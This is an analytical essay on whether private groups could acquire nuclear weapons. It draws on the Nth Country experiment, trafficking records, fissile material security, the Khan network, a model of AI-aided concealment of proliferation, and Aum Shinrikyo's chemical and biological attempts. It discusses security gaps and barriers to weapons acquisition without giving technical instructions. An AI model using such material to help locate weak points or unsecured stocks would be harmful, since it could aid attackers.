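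The physicists worked only on paper and assumed that their imaginary country could obtain fissile material and manufacture a weapon. It had explosives plants, workshops and a bunker for tests, with enough capacity for five to ten weapons a year. According to an appendix, the plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. The scenario also included a treasury, which ruled that the country could afford only one kind of fissile material.

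### Would it have worked?

When journalists tracked down Dobson and Selden in 2003, the experiment became famous as a success. The summary of Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, is that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". The recent Nautilus article goes further and concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design one. (It also attributes the project to the Pentagon. Burr had already corrected a similar mistake in the Guardian, since the laboratory belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.)

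These conclusions depend on the design having been good, and there is little public evidence that it was. The summary report includes a critique by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, but the Energy Department has blacked out most of it. In one surviving sentence, Eby and Germain noted that two of the team's figures disagreed with the laboratory's own calculations, which used computer programs that the three physicists did not have. In another, they wrote that confidence in the expected explosive force seemed "unwarranted". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Eby and Germain had little confidence that the experiment had succeeded, but the surviving sentences do not go that far. They doubted the predicted size of the explosion, and a bomb could fall well short of its designers' prediction and still do terrible damage. The blacked-out passages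 may be either more or less critical than the ones that survive.

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the doubts are serious. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he pointed out that nothing in the released text of the summary report implied that anyone except the physicists themselves expected the design to work as planned. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had done thousands of test explosions, while the three newcomers had done none. He guessed that the bomb would have had the force of a few thousand tons of conventional explosive, "if anything", compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. He thought three more experienced physicists, with some engineering and chemistry between them, might have done better.

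The best evidence on the other side in 2012 came from Dobson. He had told the Guardian that after the team's last briefing, Frank took them aside and said their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein gave this little weight because the phrase is vague and Dobson was remembering it decades later.

The records released in 2025 make it somewhat more likely that the experiment succeeded. One of them describes the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to government agencies afterward. Frank introduced these by saying that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified, that the team had used unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. He put this on record at the time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a notice inviting colleagues to one of the briefings, Robert Fulton of the State Department also wrote that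 the physicists had arrived at a "workable" design.

Neither man was independent of the laboratory, though. Frank worked there, and Fulton had attended an earlier briefing and was probably repeating what he had heard. They also didn't say publicly what counted as success. Wellerstein's claim that there was no evidence of success needs some revision, but his warning against treating the experiment as proof still seems right.

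Frank's other remarks make it harder to describe the physicists as ordinary people with access to public information. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested that they could not. The laboratory was selective in hiring physicists, especially those who had just finished their doctorates, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. He also said that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on than blueprints.

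### Later demonstrations

The experiment stayed secret until the 1990s, so people arguing in the 1970s about whether an amateur could design a bomb used other examples. The best known was John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who wanted to show that Theodore Taylor was right about how easy designing one was. Phillips described himself as an average or below-average physics student, and reasoned that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could.

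Lange tells Phillips's story in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, published in Princeton's alumni magazine. Phillips collected what he could find in public sources, made a shrewd guess about one component, and handed in a paper to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was enthusiastic. Phillips got an A. He and Dyson then told the press, because they thought the public should know that there were no secrets. Phillips became known as "the A-Bomb Kid", and according to Lange, French and Pakistani callers asked him for a copy of the paper, but he refused.

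The A that Dyson gave Phillips is good evidence that he understood the published physics, but much weaker evidence that his bomb would have exploded, which people at Princeton argued about for months. Wellerstein argues that someone working only on paper, as in the Livermore project, cannot have much confidence in the result, and he notes that critics made the same objection to Phillips's design. The Livermore design at least had professional weapons designers checking its figures. Phillips's guess is another reason for caution, since a student can get one component wrong and still earn a good mark.

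In March 1979, about two years after Phillips became famous, the government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had put the article together from unclassified sources to show that the information was not really secret. Experts agreed that his information was accurate, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, but disagreed about whether publishing it would harm the United States. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, told the court that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew the ideas in the article.

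In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) forbade publication of Morland's article because he worried that it might save a "medium size nation" from wasting time on mistakes. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists had overlooked something elementary about chain reactions, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and the work also required a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists and technicians. He also thought the article had taken skill to write. Morland had to know which facts mattered and make the right guesses, so even information that was technically public was not equally available to everyone.

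The injunction did not keep the secret for long. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive ran Morland's article in November 1979.

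The government had therefore failed to keep secret an idea that several outsiders could piece together. But knowing the idea behind a hydrogen bomb is not enough to design one that works. The Livermore physicists had recognised this when they said they could not produce a credible design without testing. Even the simpler kind of bomb would be very hard for a private group to make.

Joe Biden said in a January 2004 speech, published in the Arms Control Association's *The Paul C. Warnke Conference on the Past, Present & Future* (2004), that he had once asked the heads of the American weapons laboratories whether terrorists could build an atomic bomb from parts that anyone could buy. He was chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the time, and his question assumed a fairly well-informed group with access to some nuclear scientists. By his account, the laboratory heads told him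 several months later that they had built such a bomb, not just designed one. He had them bring the device into the Senate, where they explained how they had made it without breaking the law.

Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, used the demonstration to argue against John Mueller's view that making a bomb is extraordinarily difficult. Allison's only citation for it is Biden's speech, so his evidence is one politician's recollection. Even if Biden remembered it accurately, the device presumably contained no fissile material, which nobody can legally buy off the shelf, and Biden himself called getting that material "the real tough part". The builders also worked for the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so they knew which parts to buy and how to use them, whereas the Livermore experiment had deliberately used people who did not.

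Neither demonstration tested whether beginners could use public information to design a working bomb and build it from ordinary parts, even with the fissile material supplied. The novices at Livermore designed a weapon but never built it, and the people who built Biden's device were not novices.

### What this means for private groups

Allison also relies on the opinions of people who had designed bombs. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, wrote in an encyclopedia in 1973 that it was possible to make an atomic bomb from information in the open literature "if the essential nuclear materials are at hand". Taylor thought it "very easy" for a builder who had the material. The information has probably become easier to get since then. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), the information age is giving terrorists new ways to obtain sensitive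 nuclear information.

Designing a bomb might be easier for a private group than the experiment suggests. The Livermore physicists wanted an explosion large enough to matter to a government's army, but Taylor argued that terrorists might settle for a far smaller one in the right place. The physicists also chose the harder type of bomb because it was more interesting, which terrorists would have no reason to do. Dobson and his colleagues acknowledged that they could have finished a design of the easier type much sooner.

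But the experiment studied what a government of modest means could do. Its imaginary country could spend tens of millions of 1960s dollars, employ several hundred people to make plutonium and run a weapons factory in territory it controlled. Without those resources, a private group would have only a design on paper. Selden, who worried about nuclear terrorism for the rest of his career, thought a terrorist group could certainly develop a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". Those are demanding conditions, and his work at Livermore did not test whether a private group could meet them.

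The experiment therefore supports only a small part of the premise that private groups have long been able to build a nuclear weapon. Since the 1960s, a few very good physicists could probably have produced a plausible design without classified information, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why no private group has had a bomb. If such groups were unable to build one, the obstacle must have been something else, such as getting fissile material or having the practical skill to make a working weapon.

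## Material, skill and suppliers

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told Canadian members of parliament that making fissile material took more than 90 per cent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Like Mueller, he thinks no terrorist group could make fissile material, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Bunn still takes nuclear terrorism seriously. He said that studies by several governments had repeatedly concluded that terrorists who already had the material could plausibly make a crude bomb, though one too unsafe and inefficient for a state to want. He thought this would take a well-organised group that could keep a technical project going for a long time. The figure of 90 per cent explains why no private group has made its own material, but it also means that a thief with enough material would have skipped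 the hardest part of the job.

### How well governments guard their stocks

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. About 1,240 tonnes was highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes was plutonium. Inspectors and other outside monitors cover less than a tenth of the total. This low coverage has limited bearing on theft, because inspectors mainly check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and each government is responsible for protecting its own material from thieves.

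Governments have sometimes protected nuclear weapons and material badly. Bunn (2012) writes in *Beyond Crises* that in the 1950s and 1960s the American Atomic Energy Commission had no rules on how private companies should protect weapons-usable material, and assumed they would look after anything so valuable. A veteran of American nuclear security told Bunn that the only reason the United States had not lost a nuclear weapon before 1973 was that nobody had tried to take one.

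If the veteran was right, something other than good security kept American bombs out of private hands for nearly thirty years. This is some of the better evidence that private groups were not very interested in them. But it is one man's judgement, and potential thieves may have assumed that the guards were better than they were. The most serious suspected theft of the period, of hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a company in Pennsylvania, also seems to have had nothing to do with terrorists. Bunn thinks that, on balance, the evidence suggests senior managers took the uranium for Israel.

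American rules became stricter mostly after shocks, such as the attacks at the 1972 Munich Olympics and on September 11, 2001. Security has also improved elsewhere. In 2019 Bunn and two colleagues wrote, in the Belfer Center's *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, that it had improved "dramatically" over three decades. National leaders held four nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, credits the summits with driving progress in which fifteen countries got rid of their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. Only two more have done so since.

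Later assessments are more pessimistic. Twenty-two countries still have weapons-usable material, and Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) thinks governments are paying less attention to its security than at any time in decades (*Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, 2025). NTI publishes an index that scores countries on how they protect such material. Its *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with the material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the index began.

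It is hard to know how much a drop of 2.5 points matters. The Belfer Center report notes that the index records whether countries have certain rules, which may differ from how well guards and alarms work. Governments keep the details secret for good reason, and experts have no agreed way to measure security at a particular site. Outsiders can count only one improvement with confidence, the complete removal of material from a place.

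Neakrase notes that nuclear material is easier to steal in transit or in a conflict, and cites reports that Iran moved roughly 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the attacks of June 2025. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026), IAEA director general Rafael Grossi believed that just over 200 kilograms of near-bomb-grade uranium was underground at Isfahan. Officials worried that the stockpile had been moved.

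### What the trafficking figures show

The IAEA has recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency thinks 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use, and it could not establish intent in another 24 per cent. Most of the material that went missing came from hospitals and industry.

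Cases involving material for a bomb are rare. The IAEA's *ITDB Factsheet 2019* (2019) lists twelve confirmed incidents of trafficking in highly enriched uranium and two in plutonium between 1993 and 2018. Police and customs officers usually seized only grams, and they last seized kilograms in 1994. States reported 236 incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reporting of older incidents, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA (2025) linked only three of the 147 incidents in 2024 to likely trafficking or malicious use.

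The IAEA's figures leave out cases that governments will not confirm. Bunn counted about twenty well-documented thefts or smuggling cases by 2012. One of them, the 1992 theft of 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, was missing from the agency's list. NTI's *Illicit Trafficking* gives a similar number and adds that none of the cases involved enough material for a bomb.

A more serious objection is that the police often seized material that nobody had reported missing. Its owners either had not noticed the loss or had kept quiet about it. Nobody therefore knows how many smugglers succeeded, because the seizures include only those who were caught.

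By 2006, no known case of stolen uranium or plutonium had come close to a sale to a real buyer. In an article that year, which BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation* quotes at length, Bunn warned that competent thieves with real buyers might be the ones who never get caught. In June 2011, police in Moldova arrested six people who had 4.4 grams of weapon-grade uranium and claimed they could get kilograms more. Bunn thought this was potentially the most serious case in years, because there seemed to be a real buyer, who was still at large.

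Even if a few thefts have gone unnoticed, a private group would still have great difficulty getting enough material for a bomb. Buyers and sellers each have to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent, which Bunn considered a major barrier. The trafficking record fits the view that material is very hard to get, but it can't establish how much has leaked. Non-use can't establish this either, because it would be circular to infer from non-use that little material has leaked and then use that to explain non-use.

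### Skill that nobody can write down

A group with a design and the material would still have to make the weapon. Some of the knowledge it needed would be tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and by working beside experts, and cannot fully put it into words. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who relied heavily on judgement built up over years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the bomb could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view. If governments stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the people with the skill would retire and die. Even with all the documents, a later generation would still need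 to work out a good deal again.

British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of it, yet both countries needed years to build their own. This is some evidence that a lack of skill slows bomb-building. But both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium, so the delay is a poor measure of how much skill they lacked.

The Livermore experiment counts against the stronger forms of the argument, since its newcomers had no weapons designer to teach them. Anyone starting again would also know that a bomb is possible. So the case for uninvention is probably stronger for the advanced weapons in modern arsenals than for the crude bomb a private group might settle for.

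But a group would need practised people most for manufacturing, which the experiment left out. A secret group cannot advertise for them or learn from repeated tests. Al-Qaeda's leaders met Pakistani nuclear scientists and seem to have understood that they needed help.

### Four stages of spread

In his essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery of Reed College describes tacit knowledge as one of many obstacles. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages because people who worry about leaks tend to look only at the first.

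| Stage | What happens | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to the technology | Export controls, monitoring, sabotage |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Tacit knowledge, complexity, weak industry or institutions |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to include it | Bad management, weak motivation, dependence on foreign parts |
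| Stabilisation | Other countries act to contain or reverse the effects | This stage is itself a limit, through arms control, norms and measures to build confidence |

Montgomery tests the scheme on A.Q. Khan's network because it looks like the case where a leak should have done the most to spread nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took them home to Pakistan. He later ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and sold centrifuge technology abroad through a network of foreign businessmen and workshops. The network was partly a private business and partly an offshoot of a state laboratory, and people still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales. Its known customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea.

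Khan stole plans for a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and his copies were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions, so the people who used them had trouble telling which details mattered.

Adoption was slow as a result. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to use Khan's plans. Montgomery cites an estimate from Kemp's centrifuge study that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own needed two on average. Libya and Iran had the same difficulties and also received used and broken parts. Khan later said that they "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

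Integration also went badly for other reasons. In Pakistan, competition between the uranium and plutonium teams harmed the work. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed, but could not test one with a new design until 2009. Libya may not have tried very hard, because it may have wanted its programme as much for a bargaining chip as for weapons.

The network also helped the governments trying to stop it. Because all its customers' centrifuges used the same parts, intelligence services knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they had the ship BBC China intercepted after following its cargo from the factory. The discovery of the network exposed parts of its customers' programmes. Libya gave up its programme, and knowledge of the machines helped in sabotaging Iran's centrifuges with the computer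 virus Stuxnet.

North Korea did better than the other two. It chose a superior Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not noticeably speed up its first bomb. His help probably did enlarge the arsenal.

### Did the network speed up proliferation?

Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig argues that Khan's network accelerated it, in line with his earlier statistical study. Outside help can let a country skip steps that it would otherwise have to work out by itself. Kroenig counted at least fourteen transfers of sensitive technology between 1958 and 2002.

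Montgomery observes that governments that look for help are often the least able to use it, which weakens his comparison with countries that worked alone. If he is right, Libya might have failed with or without Khan, and the poor results of Khan's customers do not show that his help held them back. A fair test would compare Libya with a country of similar ability that received no help.

Iran is also a difficult case for the view that the affair was a success for non-proliferation. Its programme began with Khan's technology and eventually produced the near-bomb-grade uranium that inspectors were trying to locate in 2026. Montgomery could answer that Iran might have produced such uranium sooner with a simpler machine of its own, but nobody can check that.

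On the question of private groups, the disagreement matters less than who the customers were. The supplier had few apparent scruples, yet as far as anyone knows he sold only to governments. That is some evidence that a black market in nuclear technology does not by itself give private groups a way to the bomb. It is weaker evidence about what those groups wanted, since most of what he offered was useless without a large enrichment plant.

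### Why a state would hardly hand over a bomb

A private group could, in principle, avoid these difficulties if a government with nuclear weapons gave it a bomb. American leaders used this possibility as one of their main justifications for invading Iraq in 2003. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined it in a 2013 study and in a policy brief from International Security, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*.

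They start from the motives of the leader who would have to approve giving terrorists a nuclear weapon. A leader who did not care about retaliation could launch a nuclear attack directly. Using terrorists makes sense only for a leader who expects the attack to stay anonymous, so the argument depends on how often terrorists remain unidentified after an attack.

Lieber and Press used a database of attacks from 1998 to 2008 to measure how often investigators identify the perpetrators. The database covered more than 18,000 attacks, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators had traced 73 per cent of the high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators. The rate was 97 per cent for attacks that killed at least ten people on the soil of the United States or a major ally. The more people an attack killed, the more likely investigators were to identify the group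 behind it. A nuclear attack would presumably set off the largest investigation in history.

These figures concern the group that carried out the attack. Lieber and Press did not count how often investigators then identified a sponsor. They argued that this would be easy because few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and a government would trust a bomb only to a group it knew well. They wrote that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Pakistan is probably no longer the only one. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017, and Iran has since accumulated its near-bomb-grade uranium, but investigators would still have very few suspects.

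*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, called it uncertain whether the threat of being traced would deter a supplier. It was written before Lieber and Press's study, when the debate was largely about nuclear forensics, which means tracing material by its physical characteristics. Lieber and Press reply that investigators usually identify terrorists by ordinary means such as intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies. But terrorists often want credit for an ordinary attack, while a group carrying a state's bomb would have good reason to hide the state's role. The rate of 97 per cent may therefore be somewhat too optimistic for a nuclear attack.

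A sponsor would not need to believe in anything like 97 per cent to be deterred, however, because even a modest chance of nuclear retaliation is a terrible risk to take for someone else's attack. The sponsor would also lose control of the weapon, and Roecker gives examples of armed groups that acted against the interests of the governments supporting them. The argument is strong when a national leader makes the decision deliberately, but much weaker when officials sell or give away material on their own initiative, as Khan may have done with technology, or when a government has lost control of its stocks.

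### Are the barriers falling?

New technologies could make a bomb easier to build in secret, or make a secret programme easier to find. David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of this race between governments that hide nuclear programmes and those that look for them. (David Allison is not the Graham Allison of the earlier sections.)

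The model gives concealment a score *P* and detection a score *D*, and the gap between them, *P* − *D*, determines the chance that a secret programme escapes notice. In 2025 *P* is 20 and *D* is 50, so detection is well ahead. Concealment then improves along an S-shaped curve:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the number of years since 2025, *g* is the rate of technical progress, and 120 is a ceiling that represents physical limits such as the need to produce material. Detection improves in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. A secret programme is almost certain to be discovered when detection leads by ten points, but the chance falls to about 12 per cent when concealment leads by ten, and it never goes below 10 per cent.

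Allison and Herzog consider three rates of AI progress. In "Limited AI", trends from 2000 to 2020 continue and language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which real models have since surpassed. Progress is somewhat faster in "Disruptive AI", and in "Transformative AI" the tools for concealment at first double in power about every seven months. The model also allows for a "moonshot", meaning three large, early improvements in detection, and for opportunism, in which more governments make an attempt once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

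| Scenario | Basic model | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on how many years of the decade concealment is ahead of detection. The assumed rate is 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, and about nine in ten go undetected once concealment is clearly ahead, so each year ahead adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. Concealment overtakes detection after a little over six years in Limited AI and after about one in Transformative AI, which is why the moonshot works so well in Limited AI and hardly at all in Transformative AI.

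The model's result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Concealment can rise to 120, while ordinary upgrades raise detection only to 59, so concealment must eventually exceed detection unless governments do something unusual. Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way to organise thinking and cannot predict the future. The model also counts an undetected programme as a success, although many secret programmes have failed because the people running them could not make the technology work.

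Montgomery bases his doubts on those failures. Stolen centrifuge plans did little for their buyers, so he sees less reason to expect much from tools that were not made for nuclear work. 3D printing, for example, takes considerable skill, and a hidden enrichment plant gives off the same heat whether or not its machines were printed. AI could help design components, but it could also help analysts spot suspicious sites. In one trial, however, it missed known proliferation risks. Each new route to a bomb has also tended to provoke a reaction, as when governments tightened export controls after discovering Khan's network. Montgomery therefore expects the net effect of the new technologies to be small.

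Allison and Herzog answer that past cases mostly concerned hardware, while AI may supply some of the missing skill. People in many countries already use AI in their ordinary work. Unlike blueprints, a model that can answer questions and diagnose mistakes might replace part of what a novice would otherwise learn from an expert. This is a good reason not to rely on Khan's customers as a guide, but it doesn't show how much practical skill a beginner would gain from AI in a nuclear workshop.

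Both sides are writing about states. Roecker worries that AI could also help a private group learn faster how to build a crude device, and he may be right. The group would still need fissile material, though, and Allison and Herzog themselves assume that even very advanced design tools would leave limits on how much anyone can produce. Better advice would make a theft of the material more dangerous, but without a theft or a much easier way to make the material, the group could not build a device.

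## Private groups that sought weapons of mass destruction

As far as outsiders know, only two private groups have made a serious and lasting effort to get a nuclear weapon: Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a briefing for the US Air Force, says no other organisation has matched their commitment. A few other groups have made chemical weapons or held radioactive material. These could have hurt or frightened a great many people, but could not have destroyed a city.

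A group that never uses a weapon of mass destruction may not know that it could have one, may be unable to get one or make it work, or may decide against using it. Only the last of these is evidence of restraint. It is often hard to tell which explanation is right, because most of the public evidence comes from trials, captured papers, press reports and the recollections of people who had reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

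### Aum Shinrikyo's search for a bomb

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, ran in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers would avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it by attacking people. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

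Few groups have had as much money as Aum or been as clearly willing to kill on a huge scale. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published seven months after Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, said the group had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia. Aum had also recruited more than 300 scientists by promising them well-equipped laboratories and freedom to do their own research. But RAND considers many of them second-rate. Their degrees were in subjects such as medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering, and none was clearly a nuclear physicist.

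Aum first tried to buy a bomb in Russia. Kiyohide Hayakawa, the senior member in charge of arming the group, went there 21 times between 1992 and 1995. Police later found the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" in his papers, with several prices. The Senate subcommittee's staff could not tell whether he had been negotiating with anyone or only making notes. Asahara led 300 followers to Moscow in March 1992 and met the vice-president, the speaker of parliament and Oleg Lobov, who became secretary of Russia's Security Council. The staff confirmed that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to Aum.

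None of this got Aum a nuclear weapon. Russia's nuclear energy minister refused to meet its representatives. RAND suggests that Russian officials may have suspected Aum of working for a foreign intelligence service, or feared the consequences of selling nuclear technology to a foreign sect. Conditions were about as favorable as a buyer could expect, since Aum was rich and had friends in Moscow, Russia's nuclear stocks were poorly protected, and some of its officials were probably corrupt. Aum's failure is some evidence that nuclear bombs were not for sale, but it is a single case and Aum was an unusual buyer.

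In 1993 Aum bought a sheep farm of about 500,000 acres in Western Australia, in an area with a known uranium deposit, and asked a geologist about shipping ore to Japan. The group found little uranium, and Australia then refused to let some key members back into the country. Even with a rich mine, Aum would have lacked the industrial plant needed to turn ore into fissile material, so its leaders may not have thought the plan through. Bleek reports that several members also visited the Serbian archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla to read about machines for causing earthquakes.

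Aum failed to get a nuclear weapon mainly because it lacked the ability, but Asahara was also in a hurry. He had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995 and, according to experts whom RAND cites, would have lost credibility if nothing dramatic had happened. The group put its effort into its chemical programme because that was much further along. It chose the weapon it could have soonest, and it showed no reluctance to use a nuclear one.

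### Germs and nerve gas

Aum's biological programme is a better test of what money can buy, because the group kept at it for years. Most of what is public about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former members, some on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological work before. The Japanese police had focused more on the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

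Aum tried to make botulinum toxin, a very strong poison, and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Between 1990 and 1993 it released large quantities of its products in and around Tokyo, near targets including the parliament and the main international airport. As far as anyone can tell, no one fell ill. One member fell into a vat of supposed toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no symptoms afterwards. In 1995 the Senate subcommittee's staff listed anthrax and botulism among the weapons Aum had produced, but the interviews suggest neither product could have harmed anyone.

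Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous form of either organism, and that it would almost certainly have failed at a later step if it had. The head of the programme, Seiichi Endo, had been trained to work with viruses, but both of Aum's projects involved bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Nuclear weapons designers also depend on this sort of tacit knowledge. Aum's leaders added to the group's problems by exaggerating the progress of their own projects to please Asahara.

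In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded from the program's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism was considerably harder than people supposed. Asahara instead decided that American officials had been exaggerating the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

The group had more success with chemical weapons, which Danzig thought depended less on hands-on experience. On 27 June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto, partly to kill judges who were expected to rule against it. Tokyo Weekender reports eight dead and more than 500 injured. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. The encyclopedia article *Tokyo subway sarin attack* counts 14 dead. Older accounts give 12 or 13, partly because some of the injured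 died later. Bleek writes that the group's attempts to assassinate individuals with chemical agents all failed, but Japan's Ministry of Justice lists a murder with VX, another nerve agent, in December 1994.

Aum was clearly willing to kill, but with all its money and staff it managed two sarin attacks that together killed 22 people. That was a terrible crime, but far from the apocalypse Asahara wanted. The group kept returning to its weapons after every failure, and Danzig and colleagues were less reassured by its record than might be expected. Fox News summarised their conclusion as a warning that even seemingly marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck.

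### Why nobody stopped Aum

The Japanese police were slow to act against Aum, which gave the group time to persist. The Senate subcommittee's staff traced murders, kidnappings and burglaries back almost to the date when Aum became a legal organisation. In 1989 members killed a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building in 1993, the police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. Danzig's study called the pursuit of the group "remarkably lax", and Japan's strong legal protection for religious organisations was part of the reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001) describes the authorities as unprepared even when the attack came.

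Limited police action had a large effect on Aum's weapons programmes. In 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. Danzig thought that the way such paranoia disrupts weapons programmes deserved more attention.

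Foreign intelligence services did no better than the Japanese police. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that no American agency had regarded Aum as dangerous before the subway attack, although the group had offices in New York and tens of thousands of followers in Russia. One counterterrorism officer told them that Aum was not "on anybody's radar screen". The agencies had been watching mainly governments, and they had little reason to look for a weapons programme inside a religious movement that had begun as a yoga school. The Japanese police had not warned them about one.

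Aum's biological attacks therefore make it hard to treat the public record as complete. For about three years, a group with thousands of members repeatedly tried to kill large numbers of people in one of the world's biggest cities, and nobody outside the group noticed. We know about these attempts because a different weapon worked and the group's surviving leaders stood trial. A sect that had tried the same things, failed and then lost interest might have left no record.

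Aum later renamed itself Aleph and renounced violence. In 2000 Japanese police found that members had collected restricted information on nuclear facilities in several countries and kept files on 75 researchers. A spokesman said the group wanted to know how to respond to an accident at a power station. RAND could not tell whether the members had been considering sabotage or working out where it would be safe to live.

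### What al-Qaeda wanted and what it had

In January 1999, Osama bin Laden said that acquiring weapons for the defence of Muslims was a religious duty, and that if he had acquired nuclear weapons, he thanked God for it. In November 2001, while American aircraft were bombing Afghanistan, he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent" and might use them if the United States used such weapons first.

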